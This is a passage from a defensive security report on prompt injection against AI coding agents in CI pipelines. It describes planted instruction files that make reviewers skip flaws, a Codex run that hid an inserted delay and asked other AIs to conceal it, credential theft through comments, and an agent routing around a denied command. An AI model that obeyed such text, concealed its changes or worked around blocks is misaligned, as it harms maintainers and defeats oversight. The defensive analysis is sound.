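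*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this failure on live infrastructure. The researchers' program, also called GitInject, creates a temporary public repository, installs a workflow, opens a pull request or issue containing an attack, and waits for the run to finish. It then checks the result through GitHub's interface, for example by looking for a token in a comment, and deletes the repository. When an attack aimed to make the reviewer miss a flaw, a language model judged the review, and the researchers checked every verdict themselves.

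The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The attacks were meant to steal credentials, distort a review, list private repositories or run up the owner's bill. Not every attack suited every workflow, so there were 23 combinations. The researchers ran each combination five times with each model they tried with it. In 15 combinations, the attack worked against at least one model. On GitHub, each set of five runs gave the same result every time.

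The attack on the reviewer's judgement needs neither a shell nor a credential. The researchers' pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret values, and a CLAUDE.md file that put such comparisons outside the review's scope on the grounds that a separate security team handled them. Claude followed the restriction and reported only minor issues. When the researchers submitted the same module without the file, Claude found the flaw. A stranger who submits a change to the package can therefore influence which of its faults Claude reports to the maintainers.

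### The same text by two routes

Isbarov and colleagues put the instruction file's text in the pull request description to separate the effect of the file from the effect of its wording. They compared the two routes using two attacks on each of seven models. In ten of the fourteen comparisons, the attack worked only through the instruction file. In the other four, it worked through both routes.

| Model | Attacks that worked through pull request or issue text | Attacks that worked through an instruction file |
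| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 each | 2 of 2 each |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 each | 2 of 2 each |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The table leaves out the attack that runs up the owner's bill, in which the attacker only tells the agent to keep working. It succeeded in all four workflows where the researchers tried it, including one with Claude Opus 4.7. With that model, one such pull request cost the owner about $1.11 when the agent complied and $0.32 when it refused.

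Two of the newest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both instruction-file attacks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed the hostile instructions in both. Two attacks per model are too few to show whether the models that resisted would also resist other wording, and the researchers do not know what caused the resistance. An owner who upgrades the model might gain some protection but could not tell how much.

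An attack that worked only with exact phrasing would be less worrying, so Isbarov and colleagues had a model reword each attack ten times and ran the new versions against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twenty versions placed in the instruction file worked, and all twenty placed in the description failed.

They also ported two of the attacks to GitLab and Hugging Face, using Claude Code in workflows they wrote themselves. The instruction file worked in all five runs of both attacks on both platforms. Text in the pull request's description failed on GitLab, as it had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face it stole a token in all five runs and distorted the review in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives both kinds of text the same authority, but did not examine it closely enough to confirm this.

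Five runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Five failures are compatible with a true rate as high as 43.4%, and five successes with one as low as 56.6%. The researchers also changed the trigger in Google's example workflow from `pull_request`, which withholds secrets from forks, to `pull_request_target`, which Google documents with a security warning. The theft of the Gemini API key depends on that change. The Claude and Codex workflows kept `pull_request`, under which a pull request from a fork normally cannot access the model's API key. Their results therefore apply most directly to pull requests from branches inside the repository, or to repositories whose owners have found another way to give strangers an automatic review.

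The models and products have also changed since then. Isbarov and colleagues reported the flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing, and they warn that the result in any cell of the table may now be different.

### What simulated tests miss

Most earlier tests of prompt injection used simulators, in which a program answers the agent's tool calls with invented results. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, with their own live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen of the attacks succeeded on real runners.

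AgentDojo missed ten of the fourteen successful attacks and raised eight false alarms. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all fourteen and raised no false alarms. They still agreed with the live results more often than AgentDojo did, 79.7% of the time against 73.9%. A simulator that labelled every attack harmless would also score 79.7%, because 55 of the 69 attacks failed.

The misses happened because a simulated shell lacks things that a real runner has, such as the token that GitHub's checkout step leaves on disk. The false alarms happened because the simulator did not enforce the real sandbox and network limits. The size of the gap partly reflects the choice of tests, since six of the ten underlying attacks depended on things that exist only on a live runner. The researchers say that none of the simulators was designed for CI and that one that modelled the runner more accurately would do better.

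Live testing also showed that an attack that looked serious did not work for outsiders. A language model had suggested that a failing test could print instructions into the CI log, which a repair agent would then read and follow. This moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs from the repository owner's account. But the repair workflow never started when the attack came from an outsider's fork, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks before it runs. The package's maintainers should likewise test their defences from an unprivileged account, in a copy of the repository that holds no real secrets.

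### Poisoned rules that a developer adopts

An instruction file can also reach an agent because the user chose to install it. Developers share rules files in public collections. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, March 2025) describes an attack on this practice, which the security company Pillar named the Rules File Backdoor. A rules file that looked harmless contained instructions written in invisible Unicode characters that the model could still read. When the researchers asked Cursor for a simple web page, it added a script from an outside site and did not mention the script in its reply.

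An instruction file affects everyone who uses an agent on the project, and it often carries over when somebody forks the repository. Cursor and GitHub both replied that users were responsible for what they accepted. On 1 May 2025, GitHub began warning readers when a file contains hidden Unicode text. This helps against concealment, but it would not have flagged GitInject's scope restriction, which worked in ordinary, visible text.

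Later that year, *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often coding editors obey a poisoned rules file. The test program, AIShellJack, inserted 314 different malicious requests into rules files from a popular public collection. The requests covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. The program then asked the editor to tidy up some code and recorded which commands the editor ran.

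In Cursor's automatic mode, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. In a comparison of editors and models on one of the projects, the lowest success rate was 41.1%, for GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 69.1% in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot, so both the editor and the model affected the rate.

These high figures come from a set-up that favoured the attacker. The researchers let the editors run commands without asking, ran each test once, and counted an attack as successful even if the editor completed only part of it. Of the successes they checked by hand, 89.6% were complete. Both named models are now old. The wording also mattered more than in GitInject's rewording test. Of a subset of 20 requests, 15 succeeded when the file presented them as a mandatory first step for debugging, but none did when it did not call them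 mandatory. The task the developer gave the editor made little difference.

An attack can still succeed when the terminal is blocked. In another 314 tests, Liu and colleagues asked the editor to write the harmful action into the project's source code, and 277 of the resulting programs contained it. A developer who later ran one of these programs would carry out the attack without seeing a request for approval. The package's test jobs hold no secrets for such code to steal, but a maintainer who runs the branch on her own laptop could expose any secrets stored there.

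*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), a follow-up from the same project, calls the problem a "fundamental architectural flaw" rather than a bug in one product. That fairly describes how editors load these files, but it is too strong if it means that every model must obey them, as GitInject's two resistant models show.

### A dependency that writes the file

An instruction file can also appear during the agent's run without anyone having contributed or installed it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's security researchers prepared a malicious library and used it in a small project. A developer asked Codex to change a greeting. When the build ran the library, it detected the Codex environment and wrote a new AGENTS.md. Codex followed the file's instructions, inserted a five-minute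 delay into the program and did not mention the delay when it reported the change. Codex also added a comment asking other AI tools not to mention the delay, and the pull request summary omitted it.

NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly add to the risk of a compromised dependency and that it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", because the library could already run code before it wrote the file.

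OpenAI's answer is convincing when the agent can do no more than the code in its container, since the library could have inserted the delay into the source file itself. It is less convincing when the agent has tools outside the container. The package's agent can comment on issues through a program that keeps the token out of the container, so a malicious library cannot post directly. But the library could write an instruction file that gets the agent to post for it, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The attack also produces a more persuasive pull request, because the agent adapts the hostile change to the code and supplies an innocent explanation.

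Reviewing the repository's instruction files would not catch a file added this way, because it was never in the repository. To block this route, the agent's program would have to load its instructions before any of the project's code runs and ignore instruction files that appear later.

### What each defence costs

Isbarov and colleagues tested several workflow-level defences against their nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave each protected reviewer five ordinary tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation, to check whether the defence interfered with normal work.

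| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that still worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Do not leave the checkout token on disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
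| Recommended set: token off disk, restricted tools, no Markdown files | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Recommended set, trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The obvious first step is to set `persist-credentials: false`, which keeps the checkout token off the disk. This stopped three attacks and broke nothing, but it does not protect other credentials and may not remove every copy of the token. According to the researchers' inventory, the Gemini workflow already used this setting, and their attack still recovered a GitHub token from elsewhere on the runner.

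With the recommended set in place, an attacker can still inflate the bill or ask for approval in the pull request's description. Filtering by author stops both attacks, but the agent then no longer reviews strangers' work. The package's maintainers set up the agent largely to help with that work, so they would lose much more than the drop from four tasks to three suggests.

The author filter alone did better in this test than the full set of measures. Both stopped all nine attacks, but the agent completed one more task with only the filter. The filter did this well because the test only used attacks from authors outside the trusted list. It would not stop a hostile instruction file that was already merged, or an attacker using a trusted contributor's account. The other measures are meant for those cases, which the table does not cover.

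Removing the agent's ability to merge stopped none of the attacks, because none of them needed it. The package's agent already cannot merge, but its maintainers would still read a clean review of a flawed security module and might check the module less carefully as a result.

### Which copy the agent loads

Removing all Markdown files is a rough way to exclude instruction files, because it also hides legitimate documentation and misses other formats. Isbarov and colleagues point out that the Gemini CLI can load custom commands from TOML files, and that Claude Code Action supports tools defined in Python and TypeScript. They did not test these as routes for an attack. A longer list of forbidden paths would cover them, but it would need updating whenever a new release added another.

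Alternatively, the reviewing agent can load instructions only from the protected branch. It then follows the CLAUDE.md that the maintainers have merged and treats the contributor's version as part of the change under review. Code-owner rules can require owners to review instruction files, but this review cannot protect the agent from an unmerged file because it applies at the merge, after the agent has already read the file.

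| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Load from the protected branch | An unmerged file instructing the agent | Hostile files that somebody merged | Maintainers cannot try out new instructions in the same pull request |
| Exclude all instruction files | Every file on the list, merged or not | Formats missing from the list | The agent does not know the project's conventions |
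| Require owner review | Unnoticed changes to the merged file | Unmerged files, and text the owner misjudges | A maintainer's attention |

The package needs the first and third together. Loading from main is only as safe as what the maintainers merge there, and a bad line in a merged file affects every later run. The agent could propose such a line, for example if a stranger's issue steered it into adding a "convention" to AGENTS.md alongside a harmless fix. Backslash Security, a company that reported a similar weakness in Codex's command-line program, advises owners to audit instruction files "like a Makefile", the file that controls how a program is built. That level of care is about right, because a mistake in either file can cause unwanted code to run.

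Anthropic has moved towards loading configuration from the protected branch. Its GitHub action used to read `.mcp.json`, a settings file that lists tool servers to start, from the pull request under review. According to *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, an outsider could use that file to run code on the runner and steal the workflow's secrets once the action ran. The action started the listed servers automatically, so the attacker did not have to persuade the model. Since version 1.0.74, the action has restored `.mcp.json` and the `.claude` directory from the base branch before the agent starts.

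The database entry does not mention CLAUDE.md, the file used in GitInject's attacks, so owners should check that their version also restores it, including any copies in subdirectories. They should also check which action they use, because the lower-level claude-code-base-action does not restore configuration from the base branch, according to a June 2026 copy of Anthropic's security guide.

For some triggers, the same guide recommends placing the base branch at the root of the agent's workspace and the pull request in a subdirectory. This is better than a list of forbidden files because the agent starts among files the maintainers have approved, whatever their format. It still depends on the agent not picking up instructions from the subdirectory, and some agents, such as Codex, search the directory tree for AGENTS.md files.

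By contrast, GitHub (2026) announced on 17 July 2026 that its AI reviewer, Copilot code review, now reads custom instructions from the head branch, which contains the proposed changes, instead of the base branch. This lets developers test new instructions before merging them. The reviewer also began to read CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and REVIEW.md. GitHub's documentation still described this behaviour in September.

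This is convenient for a team whose members all have write access. In a public project, however, it lets a pull request carry instructions for its own reviewer, and neither the announcement nor the documentation mentions an exception for forks. GitInject did not include this product, so how readily it would follow a hostile file is unknown. On the same day, GitHub put the reviewer behind a firewall, which makes it harder to send out secrets but does not stop a hostile file from influencing the review. An owner who counts the product's reviews as approvals should at least exclude those of pull requests that change an instruction file.

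### Following conventions without obeying their author

Isbarov and colleagues doubt that vendors can remove the trust placed in instruction files and still keep the files useful. The agent has to learn a project's conventions somehow, and those conventions would serve no purpose if it were free to ignore them.

A description in an instruction file can change what an agent does, just as a command can. The agent therefore cannot protect itself by accepting descriptions, such as "The tests are in this directory", and refusing commands, such as "do not report this fault". GitInject's file, for example, contains the claim that another team reviews token comparisons. That arrangement would be ordinary in a large company, and a reasonable reviewer who believed the claim would skip those comparisons. The agent can judge whether the claim is plausible, but its truth depends on who wrote it, which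 the text cannot establish.

The maintainers can instead limit what a convention can change. Many conventions do not need to be written in prose. A formatter can enforce code style from its own settings, and a workflow on the main branch can specify the test command. The agent then benefits from both without reading a stranger's description of them.

For reviews, the maintainers could let conventions add findings but never remove them. Let F(d, i) be the faults that the agent reports in change d when it has instructions i, and F(d, ∅) those it reports with no instruction file. If the maintainers receive

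F(d, ∅) ∪ F(d, i)

then no instruction file can suppress a fault that the agent reports without one. In GitInject's test, the review without the file did find the flaw. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement as a defence, and it would roughly double the cost of each review. It would also bring back the false alarms that honest conventions exist to prevent, so the maintainers might reserve it for files where a missed fault could reach a release. The pull request's description and code could still mislead both reviews.

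An agent that writes code is harder to limit in this way, because the conventions it follows affect everything it writes and there is no list of findings to combine. It has to take its instructions from the file the maintainers have merged, and the maintainers have to treat its output as though the agent may have followed a different file.

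## Keeping credentials from the agent and checking its writes

An agent that follows a stranger's instructions can do harm by giving away a credential or by using one to change something. The maintainers can prevent much of this by keeping credentials out of the agent's container and letting the agent only propose changes. Another component then checks each proposal and carries out those that pass. A change made this way is called a staged write.

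GitHub Agentic Workflows, an open-source tool that runs agents inside CI, follows this design. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub moved it out of preview on 28 October 2026 and offers it on its Free, Team and Enterprise plans. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the tool uses this design because everything in an ordinary Actions job shares one trust domain. An agent there could therefore read credentials, interfere with its own tool servers and connect to any host.

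### A workflow fixed before the agent reads anything

To set up issue triage, the package's maintainers would write a Markdown file that tells the agent in plain English how to choose labels and when to comment. Settings at the top of the file specify the trigger, the permissions, the websites the agent may contact and the kinds of change it may propose. A compiler turns this file into an ordinary Actions workflow, which GitHub runs. A stranger's text can therefore influence what the model does within the agent's job, but it cannot add a job or a permission.

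According to the May 2026 version of GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler also rejects invalid settings, pins each action to an exact commit, and can run three security scanners on the result. In strict mode, the default, it refuses to give the agent's job write permissions or to accept wildcards in the list of websites. The maintainers still need code-owner review for both the Markdown file and the compiled one, because a merged change to either could loosen these settings for later runs.

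When somebody opens an issue, a first job checks the role of the account that triggered the run. The maintainers would have to open this check to everyone, since the agent is there to read strangers' issues. A second job cleans the text by removing control characters and links to unapproved sites, and by turning HTML tags into ordinary text in parentheses. This conversion keeps the words of a hidden HTML comment, so the agent still receives them. GitHub acknowledged in its February 2026 guidance, *Security Best Practices*, that the data an agent fetches "can still manipulate AI behavior".

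Another filter can keep strangers' text from the agent altogether. It ranks content by its author's standing and by whether a maintainer has merged it, and withholds anything below a chosen level. In public repositories, the default level admits only content from owners, members and collaborators. A triage agent would be little use at that level, so the maintainers would have to lower the level or have a trusted person label individual issues as approved.

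### An agent without keys

The agent's job has read-only permissions, and the agent runs in a container on a private network. It can reach the outside only through three trusted components.

| Component | What the agent uses it for | What the component holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firewall | Visiting websites and downloading dependencies | The list of permitted domains |
| API proxy | Sending prompts to the model | The key for the model |
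| MCP gateway | Calling tools, such as one that reads issues | The tools' keys, including any GitHub token |

The API proxy is a credential proxy. It receives the agent's request without a key, adds the key and forwards the request to the model's provider. Because the agent never receives the key, a stranger's prompt cannot make the agent reveal it, however it is worded.

Any program in the container can still use the key through the proxy, which accepts requests from all of them. GitHub warns owners not to treat the proxy as a check on which program is calling. A hostile test in the container could run up the maintainers' model bill. This risk has mattered more since June 2026, when GitHub announced in *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) that organisations could pay for model use directly. Budgets for individual users do not apply to that spending, so an organisation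 needs its own budget and a cap on tokens per run.

Coding agents also need compilers and other programs, which an empty container lacks, so GitHub makes the runner's own files visible inside the container, mostly read-only, and covers selected directories with empty ones. *Security Architecture* describes the runner's home directory as writable by the agent, so the maintainers should check that no earlier step has saved a credential there.

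GitHub says it wanted from the beginning to give agents no access to secrets, but the tool did not fully achieve this at first. GitHub's release notes describe a fix that removed tokens, API keys and tool secrets from the environment variables visible in the container. Before the fix, a prompt-injected agent might have leaked them in workflows that use the `pull_request_target` trigger.

### From proposal to posted comment

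The agent's comment tool appears to post comments but saves them in a buffer. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of logs from such workflows, reproduces an example from the Home Assistant project. An agent checking a software update called the comment tool, which reported success and returned a temporary identifier, although it had only accepted the comment for checking.

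After the agent exits, the workflow checks the buffered changes in several ways:

- **Type:** The maintainers have listed the kinds of change the agent may make. A triage agent might be allowed to add labels and comments but not open pull requests.
- **Number:** The workflow limits each kind, for example to three pull requests per run.
- **Content:** Fixed rules remove unwanted links. The workflow also searches the agent's files for the exact values of secrets it knows about and masks them.
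- **Threats:** A second AI agent reads the proposed changes and the original prompt, looking for leaked secrets, malicious code and actions outside the task. It cannot write anything, and nothing goes out unless it finishes and returns a "safe" verdict.

A separate job then posts the comment, using a token that can write to issues but not to code. The package's agent, whose account can label and comment in the earlier design, would no longer need even those permissions. It could request a comment on issue 40, but only the separate job could post it.

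### Which layer holds when another fails

GitHub's threat model assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels and misuse the channels it has. An attacker may control everything inside the agent's container. GitHub trusts the runner's hardware and operating system, the container software, the compiler and the three components in the table. The threat model excludes covert channels, which carry signals through something not meant for communication.

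The defences form three layers, each of which should limit the damage if a layer above it fails.

| Layer, from top to bottom | What it controls | What defeats it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | The order of the jobs, and what may pass from one to the next | A plan with missing checks or permissions that are too broad |
| Configuration | Which components run, how they connect and which keys each one gets | A token or network rule that is too broad |
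| Substrate | Separation between containers, and between the agent and the network | A flaw in the operating system, container software, firewall or gateway |

If an attacker deceives the planning layer's threat-detection AI, the container still keeps the keys from the agent, and the posting job can still make only the listed kinds of change. But an attacker who breaks out of the container may reach the keys directly, in which case the checks on buffered comments won't stop them. GitHub also states that the planning layer does not correct configuration mistakes, such as a token with too much access.

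### Staged writes, sandboxes and human review

A sandbox limits what the agent's code can reach while it runs. Staging controls which of the agent's proposals another component carries out. In human review, a person judges whether a particular change is good. Product descriptions often call all three "guardrails", but having one does not provide the others.

Suppose a fix adds a malicious dependency to the package. The sandbox allows it because the agent is supposed to edit files. If the agent may open a pull request, staging allows it too, because the proposal is of the right type and within the limit. The AI checker might flag the dependency, but if it doesn't, the maintainer who reads the change has to catch it.

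Reviewing pull requests does not protect against comments, which can do harm as soon as they appear. A staged comment goes to the public page without anyone reading it first, unless the maintainers add an approval step.

Staging also covers only the changes that pass through the buffer. If the firewall lets the agent contact a web service that accepts uploads, the agent can change that service immediately. Staging doesn't cover the cache either. In GitHub's May 2026 description, the agent's job saves its cache before the AI checker returns a result, so false notes from one run could influence the next. GitHub's release notes indicate that the tool now tracks the integrity of stored data and discards older data that has no integrity record.

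### Comment and Control: filters around an agent with secrets

Many agents run in the same place as their credentials, with filters meant to stop the agents from reading or sending them. In April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University published attacks on three such agents. Text in pull requests, issues or comments led each agent to reveal credentials. According to Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), the attacks stole the repository's own credentials and extracted them through GitHub itself.

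All three companies confirmed the findings and paid rewards, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| Product | Company's response | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Rated the flaw critical and blocked one of the agent's tools | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Added more warnings to the agent's prompt | $1,337 |
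| GitHub's Copilot agent | Called it a known architectural limitation | $500 |

The attack succeeded against GitHub's agent even though it had the most protection, including filtered environment variables and a firewall, and somebody had to assign the issue to it before the attack could start. A firewall cannot prevent a leak through GitHub when the agent needs GitHub to do its work, although it blocks other destinations.

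Guan says the attack on Anthropic's product would still work in principle with different text, because the reviewing agent keeps tools it doesn't need. This is plausible, but he did not try a full bypass after the fix. Google's warnings leave the agent with the same tools and work only if the model follows them.

Owners may also have missed the fixes. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that scanning tools use to recognise a vulnerability. Pinning a version blocks fixes as well as hostile updates, and Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned a vulnerable version.

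Microsoft (2026) found a similar weakness in Claude Code's GitHub action and published it in June. The agent could read a system file that contained the key for the model and possibly other credentials. Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code. Like the blocked tool, this closes one route to a secret that is still in the agent's environment. If a separate proxy holds the key, the file won't contain it, and the owner doesn't have to find every other route to it.

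### GitLost: a leak through a permitted comment

The GitLost attack is a more useful test of staged writes because it worked against GitHub Agentic Workflows. In Levi's demonstration, a public issue looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automated process assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent read README files from a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment. Both repositories were under an account that Levi's company, Noma, used for testing.

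Read access to the organisation's other repositories made this possible. The tool does not provide that access by default. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the owner has to supply a personal access token that covers those repositories, and a February 2026 GitHub reference page also allows an app token. With either token, the gateway reads private repositories for the agent, even when the request comes from a stranger's issue. The gateway is then a confused deputy, even though the agent never sees the token.

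The fixed checks were unlikely to stop the comment. The owner had allowed comments, the agent posted only one, and a README file normally contains no secret values for the workflow to detect. A check on who triggered the run would have examined the account that assigned the issue, not the stranger who wrote it. GitHub had guardrails against such requests, but Levi tried variations until a small change in wording got past them.

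The design did keep the token from the agent and route the comment through the posting job. The failure could be called a configuration error, which GitHub had expressly said the planning layer does not prevent. But the owner's configuration was predictable, because an agent gives better answers when it can consult related repositories. Willison had also described the same combination in May 2025, when researchers got an agent with GitHub's MCP server to reveal the names of private repositories. The compiler already refuses wildcards, and it could also refuse a workflow that reads private repositories and writes public comments.

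Noma reported the flaw to GitHub before publishing it in July 2026. The flaw had no simple fix in code, so Levi's team proposed a documentation note warning owners about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the note when the findings appeared, and did not answer questions from The Register. Noma also recommends narrower permissions and limits on what agents can post publicly, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026).

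For the package, the simplest measure is a token that can read only the package's public repository. If the agent has to read private material, the maintainers need a rule that takes account of what it has read. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, describes one based on labels. Let S(x) be the secrecy labels on x and I(x) its integrity labels. An agent a may write to a resource r only if

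S(a) ⊆ S(r) and I(r) ⊆ I(a)

An agent with access to a private repository carries that repository's secrecy label. A public issue lacks that label, so the first condition fails and the monitor refuses the agent's comment, whatever the stranger wrote. The second condition prevents an agent that works with untrusted text from changing something that requires greater trust.

This would have stopped GitLost without anyone recognising the attack. Like the earlier rule for private logs, it would also block harmless answers, so the maintainers would need a way to approve exceptions. In *Under the hood*, GitHub said that rules based on whether a repository is public or private were future work, so owners should check whether their version enforces them.

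### Adoption and blocked actions in GH-AWTrace

Khelifi and colleagues found 25,014 of these workflows in 5,051 repositories, with records of about 4.1 million runs between August 2025 and September 2026. GitHub deletes public logs after at most 90 days, so they could get usable logs for only 6,040 workflows.

Most of those workflows run on a schedule, but three triggers that outsiders can often fire (`pull_request_target`, `issues` and `issue_comment`) account for about 28% of the 562,877 logs. That share only roughly indicates how often outsiders' text reaches these agents, because a workflow's settings may exclude outsiders, and a scheduled workflow may read a week's worth of their issues.

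The dataset does not show how often the defences block something. Nearly a third of the logs come from runs that ended in failure, but some of those failures came from problems with the model's provider. About a million more downloaded archives were empty. In an early check of 2,900 of these, 2,699 came from runs in which every visible job had been skipped. Some of those runs may have stopped at the role check, but a workflow can skip jobs for many other reasons.

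Three individual cases are more informative. In the first, the integrity filter withheld an issue that a triage agent tried to read, and the agent reported that it could not finish the task. The filter worked as designed, but it prevented the triage the workflow was meant to do.

In the second, an agent in Microsoft's PowerToys project tried to publish its summary with a shell command, but a rule denied the command. The agent tried another approach and succeeded. This was probably harmless, since publishing a summary was its job, but it shows that an agent may respond to a refusal by looking for a way around it.

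The third case comes from Microsoft's azure-dev repository, where a weekly workflow turns reviewers' comments into proposed instructions for Copilot. In August 2026, the agent examined 49 pull requests and proposed new rules, including one to strip credentials from web addresses in logs. The repository did not allow the workflow to open a pull request, so the agent put its proposal in a branch and an issue instead. A maintainer improved the proposal and merged it. Human review was particularly valuable here because the merged text would instruct later agents.

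### What a well-formed proposal can carry

Checking the form of an agent's output limits how much the output can reveal. An agent that picks one of five labels can convey at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits per run. An attacker who could steer those choices would need at least 111 runs to extract a random 256-bit key from a file the agent can read, whereas a single free-text comment could contain the whole key. The maintainers should therefore prefer labels and standard replies wherever they are good enough, especially after the agent has read anything private.

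A search for secret values also misses most confidential information, because customer records and unreleased plans do not look like tokens. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records.

Limits on the number of writes also have a gap, because they apply to each run separately. An agent that may open three pull requests per run can open 300 if an attacker starts 100 runs. The maintainers also need a limit across runs, or they may spend their time on plausible proposals that nobody needed. Even a single proposal can waste time or mislead. A comment might tell users that a serious fault is fixed when it isn't. It would pass the checks on type, number and links, and only someone who knew the facts could reject it.

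GitHub's AI checker is meant to catch some of these cases, but it reads the agent's output, which may contain text the attacker wrote, and by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has a 0.5% chance of fooling the agent and the checker misses 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both would fail about once in 4,000 attempts. If the checker instead misses half of the attacks that fool the agent, both would fail about once in 400. GitHub's description of the design gives no measured rate for the checker.

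The maintainers can make the failures less alike by adding conventional scanners, which GitHub supports, or by using a different model for the check. They should also decide what happens when a checker does not respond. In one log that Khelifi and colleagues reproduce, an agent sent a change to three AI reviewers, received no answer from one and carried on with the other two. Carrying on is sensible when collecting suggestions, but a security check should block the change until it returns a result, as GitHub's does.

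## What a compromised agent can still reach: a worked example

Each of these measures closes some routes and leaves others open. To find out what an attacker could still do with all of them in place, the package's maintainers can assume that the attacker already controls the agent and work out everything that control would allow.

### Permission and authority

A compromised agent's authority includes both what its own permissions allow and what it can cause others to do. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) illustrates the difference with a system's password file. Alice may write to the file and Bob may not, but Bob may send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has the authority to change the file, although a list of permissions would show that he cannot.

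Bob's authority depends on Alice's behaviour as well as on the permissions. Predicting the behaviour of every program is intractable, so Miller works with upper bounds. Let EA be the authority Bob will eventually have, TA a bound calculated from the graph of permissions alone, and BA a bound that also takes account of how some of the programs behave. Then

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

Bob cannot cause any action that lies outside either bound. TA is easy to calculate, but it assumes every program is hostile and so rules out many safe designs. BA is tighter, but it holds only if the programs behave as assumed.

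Miller also notes that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. An owner who limits the agent's permissions but ignores what its code can make the release job do has applied only least permission.

### The take-grant model

Researchers were calculating such bounds in the 1970s. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every protection system, whether someone could ever obtain a given right. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, then showed that the question can be answered quickly for one set of rules, the take-grant model.

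The model is a graph of subjects, such as users, which can act, and objects, such as files, which cannot. Each arrow carries the rights that one holds over another. Four rules change the graph:

- **Take:** if x has the take right over y, x can copy any right that y holds.
- **Grant:** if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x holds.
- **Create:** x can create a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
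- **Remove:** x can give up rights it holds.

Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, restates the 1977 result for graphs that contain only subjects. A subject can obtain a right exactly when somebody already holds it and a chain of take and grant arrows connects the two. The arrows may point in either direction, which is surprising. Suppose Bob may read a file and has the take right over Alice, who has no rights over Bob. Alice can still obtain the right to read the file:

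1. Alice creates an object n, with take and grant rights over it.
2. Bob takes from Alice the right to grant to n.
3. Bob grants n his right to read the file.
4. Alice takes that right from n.

This works only because Bob helps, and the theorem assumes that everyone does. Snyder therefore also analysed theft, where nobody who holds the right at the start may grant it to anyone. Holders can still take other actions, because an attacker might trick them into one that makes the theft possible.

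Bishop and Snyder's *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979) extended the model to cases where information moves but rights do not. For example, Baker cannot read Charlie's file, but Charlie can copy its contents into a mailbox they both use. Miller adapted his distinction between permission and authority from Bishop and Snyder's.

### Calculating an identity's reach

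A simpler graph is enough for the package. Draw an arrow from identity x to identity y if x can write something that y executes or obeys. The arrow resembles the take right, since whoever controls the code in a release job can use all of that job's rights. Let P(y) be the permissions y holds, including any it can give itself by changing a rule. The reach of x is then

R(x) = ⋃ P(y), taken over x and every y that a chain of arrows from x leads to

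Security teams make similar calculations for real systems. *Heat-ray*, by Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, uses attack graphs to combat "identity snowball" attacks, in which an intruder on one computer uses the accounts logged in there to attack others. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) presents a commercial tool that traces attack paths through GitHub organisations.

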